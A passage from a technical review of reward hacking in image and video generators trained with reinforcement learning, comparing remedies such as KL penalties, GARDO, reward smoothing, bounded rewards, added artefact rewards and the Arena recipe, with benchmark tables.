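Flicker may be another such weakness. Li, Gao and colleagues built a reward model that uses the differences between frames. When they left examples of false motion out of its training, it preferred real clips to randomly jittered copies only 53% of the time. Scorers that average single frames can't detect frames in the wrong order, though no training run described here produced scrambled clips. Similarly, Mannering and colleagues found the preference for attractive faces using edited photographs, not a generator trained to exploit it.

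### Human labels against simulated ones

No published experiment appears to show whether simulated labels make reward hacking worse than human labels do when everything else is equal. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a reward model on the same pairs, one with human labels and one with simulated labels. They would then use each reward model to train a copy of the same generator, by the same method, and have people judge the outputs at several points during training.

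Human labels don't prevent reward hacking. Optimising for HPS, which was trained on human choices, led to oversaturated colours, and optimising for VideoScore, which was trained mostly on human ratings, led to a loss of motion. Rewards that use no preference labels, such as the object detector and optical flow, led to other failures.

Simulated labels could increase or reduce over-optimisation. An AI annotator applies the same quirks to every pair, whereas the quirks of many human raters partly cancel out. But simulated labels are cheap enough to collect in much larger numbers, and Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons reduced over-optimisation.

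Ba and colleagues argue that accuracy in predicting human choices is what matters in a reward model, and that less accurate models are easier to hack. In their tests, CLIP predicted 60% of choices, HPS 73% and two newer models about 88%. One of the two test datasets came from the same earlier work as one of the newer models, which may have raised that model's score. Their argument doesn't establish whether human or simulated labels produce the more accurate reward model.

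Li, Liang and colleagues trained the same video generator, Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, by the same method with two different rewards: VideoReward, which was trained on human labels, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general-purpose VLM prompted to act as the judge. Training with VideoReward lowered the generator's VBench score for aesthetic quality from 60.9 to 59.0 and for spatial relationships from 68.1 to 62.9. Training with the VLM lowered them less, to 59.8 and 66.3. But the VLM is also far larger than VideoReward, so the difference may have nothing to do with human labels.

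The result for aesthetic quality reversed on a 14-billion-parameter generator, which the researchers trained with their own method of combining rewards. Training with the VLM lowered aesthetic quality from 65.3 to 60.7, while training with VideoReward raised it to 66.0. The VLM still led to a higher total score, 82.1 against 81.6 for VideoReward.

Pham and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the labels. They replaced most of the human labels on a set of image pairs with labels from Qwen, which slightly lowered the PickScore of generators trained with plain DPO. But plain DPO trains a generator directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, and the comparison covers only final scores. It can't show whether either set of labels would have led a generator to keep raising its reward while its pictures got worse.

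## Ways to limit over-optimisation

Developers can limit over-optimisation by constraining the generator, making the reward harder to exploit or adding rewards that cover what the first one misses. Each method has a drawback, usually slower learning, more computation or more labelling.

### What the KL penalty costs

The KL penalty keeps the generator close to its original behaviour. He et al. measured its drawbacks while developing GARDO, their alternative. In separate runs, they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO for 600 steps on a text-reading reward and for 2,000 steps on a reward from GenEval's object detector. In the table, quality is measured by HPSv3, which was not used as a training reward, and variety is the average distance between images made from the same prompt.

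| Training | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | Variety | GenEval | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.2 | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| The same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.4 | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| The same, with a KL penalty (β = 0.01) | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
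| GARDO without its diversity bonus | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.9 | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

The penalty kept quality slightly above the original generator's and preserved most of the variety, but it lowered text accuracy by 6 points and the GenEval score by 13 points. Dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies tiny differences in reward. Leaving out this division has almost no downside, but it recovered only a little quality.

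A stronger penalty can also keep the generator from learning new skills. He et al. trained a generator to draw between one and nine objects, then asked it to draw ten. Before training, it drew ten objects correctly 1% of the time. Training raised this to 28% without a penalty, but to only 9% with the penalty set at β = 0.04.

Every run in these comparisons stops after the same number of steps, so the penalised generator may look better only because it has learned less. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted much like early stopping in language models. Another GARDO experiment comes closer to a fair test. It used DiffusionNFT, which trains on freshly noised copies of the generated images instead of reinforcing the denoising steps. Without a penalty, the generator reached 0.94 on GenEval in 400 steps, and its HPSv3 score fell to 5.66. With β = 0.04, it took 1,200 steps to reach 0.90,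 but its HPSv3 score was 10.04. The penalty therefore seems to have done more than delay the fall in HPSv3, unless most of the fall in the unpenalised run happened as GenEval rose from 0.90 to 0.94.

### Penalising only the suspicious images

GARDO applies the KL penalty only to images whose reward looks too good to be true. Two cheap scorers, the Aesthetic Score and ImageReward, rate every image alongside the reward used in training. If w(r) is the share of other images in the batch that an image beats on score r, its uncertainty is

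U = w(training reward) − ½ · [w(Aesthetic Score) + w(ImageReward)].

An image that beats 90% of the batch on the training reward, but only 30% and 20% on the other two rewards, has an uncertainty of 0.65. The penalty first applies to the 10% of images with the highest uncertainty. That share grows or shrinks by a tenth when the batch's average uncertainty moves outside the range of the previous 20 rounds.

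The penalty also measures distance from a moving reference. Whenever the divergence passes a small threshold, or after 100 updates at most, the current generator becomes the new reference. This lets learning continue, but it removes the fixed limit on how far the generator can drift, and if the new reference already has a flaw, the penalty will discourage the generator from correcting it. In the longest text run, which lasted 1,400 steps, accuracy reached 0.96 while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 at step 600 to 9.51.

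The diversity bonus multiplies an image's advantage by its distance from the most similar image in its group, measured using features from DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network. It applies only when the advantage is positive, so a bad image gains nothing from being unusual. If two images have the same positive advantage but distances of 0.1 and 0.3, the second ends up with three times the advantage of the first. Since these distances are usually below 1, the published formula mainly reduces the advantage of near-copies.

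GARDO matched the unpenalised runs on the training reward and kept far more quality. It also drew ten objects correctly 38% of the time. It did not remove over-optimisation completely. In its GenEval run, the HPSv3 score was still below the original generator's, so if HPSv3 is taken as true quality, the run fails the paper's strict test of whether true quality ends below its starting point. The paper also counts the Aesthetic Score and ImageReward as unseen measures, although GARDO uses them to choose which images to penalise. With DiffusionNFT, GARDO had the highest HPSv3 score of any version, 12.17, but its variety was 14.6, a third below the original generator's.

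All of this evidence comes from images and automatic scores. He et al. leave video as an open question, because the method needs extra reward models and video generators already take a lot of compute to train.

### Clipping that works at every step

GRPO already restrains each update by clipping ρ, the ratio of a denoising step's new probability to its old one. Plain clipping restrains some steps far less than others, for a reason that follows from the formula for the ratio. Both versions of the generator draw from bell curves of equal width. If training has moved the centre by s widths, then for a step drawn by the old version

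ln ρ = s·z − s²/2,

where z is an ordinary bell-curve draw. The ratio exceeds 1 only when z is greater than s/2. This happens 31% of the time at s = 1 and 2% of the time at s = 4. The upper limit is what should stop training from pushing a well-rewarded step too far, and at large s the ratio hardly ever reaches it. Because s varies with the noise level, one clipping range also can't suit every step.

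*GRPO-Guard* regulates how the ratio is clipped and reweights the gradients across denoising steps so that no step dominates. It achieved higher gold scores than plain clipping, but in the text-reader and object-detector runs on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, its scores still ended below the original generator's. Better clipping limits the size of each update, but many small updates can still move the generator towards outputs that the reward model scores too highly.

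### Early stopping

The easiest remedy is to save copies of the generator at intervals during training and keep the best one, but it is difficult to decide which is best. *HPSv3++*, which introduces a successor to the HPSv3 reward model, reports scores for FLUX.1-dev at every hundredth step of training on HPSv3.

| Measure | Step 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 0.277 | 0.291 | 0.302 | 0.314 | 0.324 | 0.329 |
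| Aesthetic Score | 6.00 | 6.10 | 6.16 | 6.24 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| CLIP (fit to prompt) | 0.271 | 0.273 | 0.271 | 0.271 | 0.269 | 0.263 |
| GenEval | 0.870 | 0.878 | 0.893 | 0.880 | 0.870 | 0.825 |

CLIP would stop this run at step 100 and GenEval at step 200, while HPSv2 and the Aesthetic Score were still rising at step 500. HPSv2 is a close relative of the reward in training, so it is the measure least likely to reveal a problem. (These GenEval scores are comparable only with one another, since they are well above those that other papers report for the same untuned generator.)

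Early stopping also ends training for every prompt at once. If the generator has started to oversaturate sunsets but is still getting better at drawing the requested number of objects, a developer has to either stop and forgo further improvement in counting or continue and accept the oversaturation.

### Smoothing the reward

Kim and Sim argued that generators exploit sharp regions of the reward, where a barely visible change to the image changes the score a lot. Their method, Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning (RSA-FT), changes the point at which the training gradient is computed and leaves the reward model unchanged.

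At each step, the generator makes an image x. The method finds the small change to the image that would lower the score fastest,

δ = −ρ · ∇r(x) / ‖∇r(x)‖,

where ρ is now the size of the change, and it finds a similar small change ε to the generator's weights. Training then raises the score of the worsened image from the worsened generator, r(x(θ + ε) + δ), and applies the resulting update to the original weights θ. A high score that vanishes under these small changes no longer attracts the generator, while one that survives them does.

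Kim and Sim added RSA-FT to four methods that follow the reward's gradient. Two of them, AlignProp and DRTune, differ from DRaFT and ReFL mainly in which denoising steps they train through. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2 as the reward. The untuned generator scores 23.57 on HPSv2.1 and 20.55 on PickScore.

| Method | HPSv2.1 | HPSv2.1 with RSA-FT | PickScore | PickScore with RSA-FT |
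|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT | 26.87 | 28.28 | 20.67 | 20.91 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 32.02 | 20.21 | 21.53 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 35.81 | 21.96 | 22.13 |
| DRTune | 34.93 | 35.57 | 21.91 | 21.92 |

Smoothing helped AlignProp most clearly. Without it, AlignProp's PickScore ended below the untuned generator's. Smoothing raised the score by 1.32 points, which by PickScore's formula means winning 79% of comparisons. The gain with ReFL corresponds to winning 54%, and DRTune gained almost nothing. RSA-FT also raised the training reward in every row, which would not happen if it only restrained optimisation, so some of the benefit may come from easier optimisation rather than less reward hacking.

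The gains are smaller on Stable Diffusion 3, a stronger generator. Its PickScore was 22.40 before tuning, 22.33 after training with DRTune, and 22.41 with RSA-FT. Smoothing therefore prevented a small loss in PickScore but gave almost no gain over the untuned model, though ImageReward rose above its starting level.

Each update needs a second round of generating and scoring, which should roughly double the computation, and the reward has to be differentiable. Kim and Sim's study with 17 annotators favoured their method, but they describe it as too small to be conclusive. The method is also limited because a reward model that gives saturated colours high scores will still do so after any tiny perturbation.

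### A reward model that follows the generator

As a generator is trained against a fixed reward model, its images move away from those the reward model was trained on and become more alike. HPSv3++ is meant to address both changes. Its developers first collected new human labels on images from Qwen-Image, a strong recent generator. Qwen-Image made six images for each of 185,000 prompts, and annotators picked the best and worst for fit to the prompt and, separately, for looks. Both images in a pair come from the same generator, as they do in reinforcement learning.

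The developers then used two simulated judges, a VLM and the old HPSv3, to filter these human labels, dropping a pair when both judges disagreed with the annotator. This cut the pairs labelled for fit to the prompt from about 145,000 to 95,000, and those labelled for looks from 164,000 to 117,000. The filter removes careless labels, but it also removes cases where people noticed something both judges missed, which are the most useful ones for training a new reward model.

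Training on new labels can erase what a model learned from old ones. At each step, the developers therefore calculated one gradient g from the new data and another, h, from the old. If the two conflicted, meaning that g·h was not positive, they replaced g with

g − (g·h / ‖h‖²) · h,

which removes the part of the update that would undo the old learning.

In a second stage, the score also came to depend on the generator's capability, which a small network estimates from the images, and on how far training has progressed, which the developer supplies as a number from 0 to 1. The reward model was trained on unlabelled images from four generators and from checkpoints saved during reinforcement learning. Its loss encourages a wider spread of scores within each group, especially late in training. For fixed SDXL images, changing the progress value from 0 to 1 widened the spread from 1.24 to 1.60.

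Reward scores can be more spread out without being more accurate. If every score in a group is stretched by the same factor, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the effect, so the extra input can help only if it changes the order of the images or the developer normalises in another way. When two images are equally good, a reward model trained to give them different scores will do so based on something irrelevant.

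The second stage raised accuracy on human preferences from 76.5% to 86.7% on HPDv3, the older dataset. Part of that gain may come from recognising generators, since the stage includes a loss that ranks images from different generators against each other. Recognising generators cannot help on pairs where Qwen-Image made both images, yet accuracy on those pairs also rose from 74.7% to 79.1% for looks and from 79.8% to 88.1% for fit to the prompt.

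When FLUX.1-dev was trained with HPSv3++, its GenEval score peaked at 0.908 at step 400 and was still 0.903 at step 500, while the score of the run with HPSv3 had fallen to 0.825 by then. However, the HPSv3++ run ended with a lower CLIP score for fit to the prompt, at 0.246 against 0.263 for the HPSv3 run. In a human study, 12 annotators compared images generated from 100 prompts by versions of Qwen-Image trained with each reward model, and chose the HPSv3++ version 77.5% of the time.

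That is one of the stronger human evaluation results for any remedy, but it doesn't isolate the effect of conditioning on capability and stage, because HPSv3++ also has newer labels and a newer VLM. The paper adds that training with the two reward models produces less visibly different images under conservative settings. More aggressive training makes the difference more visible, but also makes reward hacking more likely with both.

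### Rewards that level off

Most training rewards higher scores without limit. In *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation*, Weng, Liang and colleagues (2026) set a score at which the incentive to raise it further weakens. They wanted to strengthen one attribute at a time, such as an oil-painting style, and trained a reward model to detect that attribute in real images.

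The researchers gave real images more weight in training the reward model if they resembled the generator's own outputs. To get outputs for this comparison, they had the generator make thousands of pairs, each from the same seed and the same prompt with and without the attribute. They also looked for images with similar content but without the attribute, so that the reward model would learn, for example, the style of oil paintings rather than their usual subjects. For "muscular", the hardest of the three image attributes, the measured strength of the attribute after training was 62.9 with a reward model trained on the selected data and 57.3 with one trained on unselected data. For anime video, the selection made almost no difference (68.6 against 68.7).

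The bounded reward replaces the raw score R with

B(R) = −η · ln(1 + e^((T − R)/η)),

whose slope is σ((T − R)/η). T is the score that a quarter of the real examples exceed, and η is half the range covered by their middle half. Suppose the middle half of real oil paintings score between 2 and 3, so T is 3 and η is 0.5. An image with a score of 1 feels almost the full push, with a slope of 0.98. At a score of 3 the slope is 0.5, and at 5 it is 0.02, so the generator gains almost nothing by looking more like an oil painting than real oil paintings do.

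GRPO needs a further change because dividing by each group's standard deviation would give a group well above the target the same advantages as one far below it, which would undo the bound. Weng and colleagues instead divide by a number that stays fixed throughout a stage of training.

The table shows their results for anime video. The first three rows use a 14-billion-parameter generator and follow the reward's gradient, and the last three use a 1.3-billion-parameter one with GRPO. "Moving clips" is the share of clips with substantial movement, and "overall quality" is the average of VideoScore2's three ratings.

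| Training | Anime style | Moving clips | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (14B) | 59.3 | 21% | 3.88 |
| Raw reward | 69.5 | 12% | 3.91 |
| Bounded reward | 68.7 | 15% | 4.00 |
| None (1.3B) | 61.7 | 12% | 3.88 |
| Flow-GRPO | 67.2 | 15% | 3.95 |
| Bounded reward, adapted GRPO | 71.7 | 28% | 3.94 |

With the bound, the larger generator scored less than a point lower on style and kept somewhat more movement and quality than without it. Movement still fell by about a third, because the anime reward doesn't measure motion and limiting it therefore doesn't protect motion. On the smaller generator, the new version beat Flow-GRPO on style and movement, but it also changed how training weights the denoising steps, so the improvement can't be attributed to the bound alone.

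The target comes from real examples, which suits a specific attribute better than general quality. It is also the same for every prompt, but Ba and colleagues found that the highest achievable score varies widely between prompts. With a single target, training would still try to raise the score on prompts whose best image falls short of it. All the measurements in the table are automatic, and the style score comes from a model trained on the same kind of attribute labels as the reward.

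### Adding rewards

If one reward doesn't measure layout and another doesn't measure visual quality, training on both should leave fewer flaws undetected, but it slows progress on each. He et al. trained a generator on a mixture of 80% text accuracy, 10% Aesthetic Score and 10% ImageReward. Text accuracy rose much more slowly than with GARDO, which uses Aesthetic Score and ImageReward only to decide where to apply its penalty.

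Combining rewards also doesn't help detect a flaw that all of them miss. Hong and colleagues found that HPS, the object detector and the VLM-based ORM were all close to guessing at whether an image was clean or contained distorted objects, so adding their scores together does not give a reliable result. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* therefore adds ArtifactReward, a reward that covers only this flaw.

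ArtifactReward works without training any weights. It prompts Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a question about whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts, and the score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". An automatic procedure rewrote the question repeatedly until it separated clean from flawed images in a set of about 200. In the test with 202 pairs, ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher 161 times and tied twice, an accuracy of 80%. ImageReward, the best of the existing models, reached 68%.

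The table shows the results when Hong and colleagues added it to five training set-ups for the smaller Janus-Pro. The scores come from WISE, the benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge. The total is weighted 70% for fit to the prompt, 20% for realism and 10% for looks. T2I-R1 is an existing recipe that combines HPS, the detector, ORM and a model that answers questions about the image.

| Original reward | Realism | Looks | Total |
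|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.612 → 0.547 | 0.359 → 0.380 |
| Detector | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.440 → 0.507 | 0.329 → 0.382 |
| ORM | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.506 → 0.510 | 0.370 → 0.396 |
| HPS and detector | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.596 → 0.521 | 0.379 → 0.401 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.495 → 0.558 | 0.568 → 0.520 | 0.392 → 0.404 |

Realism improved in every run, but the rating for looks fell wherever HPS was part of the reward, perhaps because the generator lost some of the vivid style that HPS encourages. In the HPS run, fit to the prompt hardly changed (0.296 to 0.300), so nearly all of the gain in the total score came from realism. Even the recipe with four rewards improved after the addition of a fifth that covered a weakness the four shared.

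GPT-4o gave these ratings, so they show that one VLM detected the change that another had rewarded. People may see the same improvement, but the ratings don't establish that. ArtifactReward is also a proxy, and it still misjudges one pair in five. A generator that trains on it for long enough may learn to make the distortions it misses. A tuned question has the advantage that a developer can then replace it quickly, with a couple of hundred new examples.

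### The Arena recipe

Ban and colleagues combine several of these remedies in one system and test the result with the public. When they trained the generator FLUX.2-dev on a preference model alone, either their own or PickScore, the reward kept rising after image quality had levelled off and begun to fall. Their method keeps the preference model and adds checks.

The preference model is a VLM, Qwen3.6-27B, trained on the 5 million Arena votes. During training, the researchers randomly altered the images' brightness, contrast and saturation and added pixel noise. This makes the model less vulnerable to some of the simplest ways to inflate a score.

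Two checklists cover what votes tend to miss. For the first, Gemini, a commercial VLM, turned 10,000 training prompts into 182,000 yes-or-no questions about requested content, and the faithfulness score is the share answered yes. The second has 26,000 questions about whether the image avoids unwanted additions, and its score applies only to strict prompts, which call for a literal reading. For example, a woman on a country road is a fair addition if the prompt asks for an Impressionist landscape, but not if it asks for a minimalist picture of an empty road. A language model classifies each prompt as strict or not. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts without seeing its answers and agreed with it 89.5% of the time.

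The judge also answers questions about hacks that the team had seen in earlier runs. Some questions concern only the new image, such as whether it contains garbled text that nobody requested. Others compare it with an image that the untrained generator made from the same prompt, which makes it easier to detect changes such as a cartoon drifting towards photographic realism. The judge compares each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for position.

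The three main scores are first standardised, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the batch, and then added with equal weights. Ban and colleagues found that a plain weighted average of the raw rewards worked less well. The hack detectors do not enter the sum. Instead, when one of them fires, it cancels the preference score if that score is positive:

z̄ = z − v · max(z, 0),

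where z is the standardised preference score and v is 1 if a relevant detector fires and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a cartoon prompt produces a photorealistic image with scores of 1.5 for preference, 0.4 for faithfulness and −0.2 for unwanted additions. Its total would be 1.7, but the veto removes the 1.5 and leaves 0.2. A proper cartoon with a preference score of 0.6 and the same other scores gets 0.8 and wins. Passing the detectors adds nothing to the score, so the generator can't raise its reward by producing bland images that satisfy them. However, the veto only lowers a hacked image's preference score to the average of zero, so the image still beats a clean one with a negative preference score and the same other scores.

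The combined reward becomes a weight w between 0 and 1 for each image, and the generator trains on it with DiffusionNFT. The loss is

w · ‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − w) · ‖v⁻ − v‖²,

where v is the direction that leads to the image. The prediction v⁺ moves from the old generator's prediction towards the new one's, and v⁻ moves the same distance the opposite way. A high weight therefore pulls the generator towards an image and a low weight pushes it away. Finally, the researchers train several versions with different reward settings and average the changes to their weights, because each version had its own strengths and faults.

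Users of the Arena leaderboard then compared the results. FLUX.2-dev rose from 1,133 to 1,202 points, so the trained version should win about 60% of comparisons with the original. It also passed FLUX.2-Max, which scored 1,162. Ideogram-4, already the best open model on the leaderboard, rose from 1,204 to 1,224, so its trained version should win about 53% of comparisons with the original. The new score has a margin of error of 13 points, so the true gain could be much smaller.

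This is better evidence than another automatic score, because many people judged the outputs on their own prompts. But the preference model was trained on votes from the same leaderboard, so the test can't reveal a bias that these voters share, such as a liking for attractive faces. The detectors also cover only hacks that someone has already described. And the preference model, the checklist judge and the hack detectors all use Qwen3.6-27B, so a fault that this VLM can't detect could pass every check.

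The recipe takes a lot of compute because a 27-billion-parameter judge answers about 20 questions per image on average, in addition to those about hacks. Developers can use less training data, though. Ban and colleagues report that training on a subset of 1,000 examples recovers some of the gains of full-scale training.
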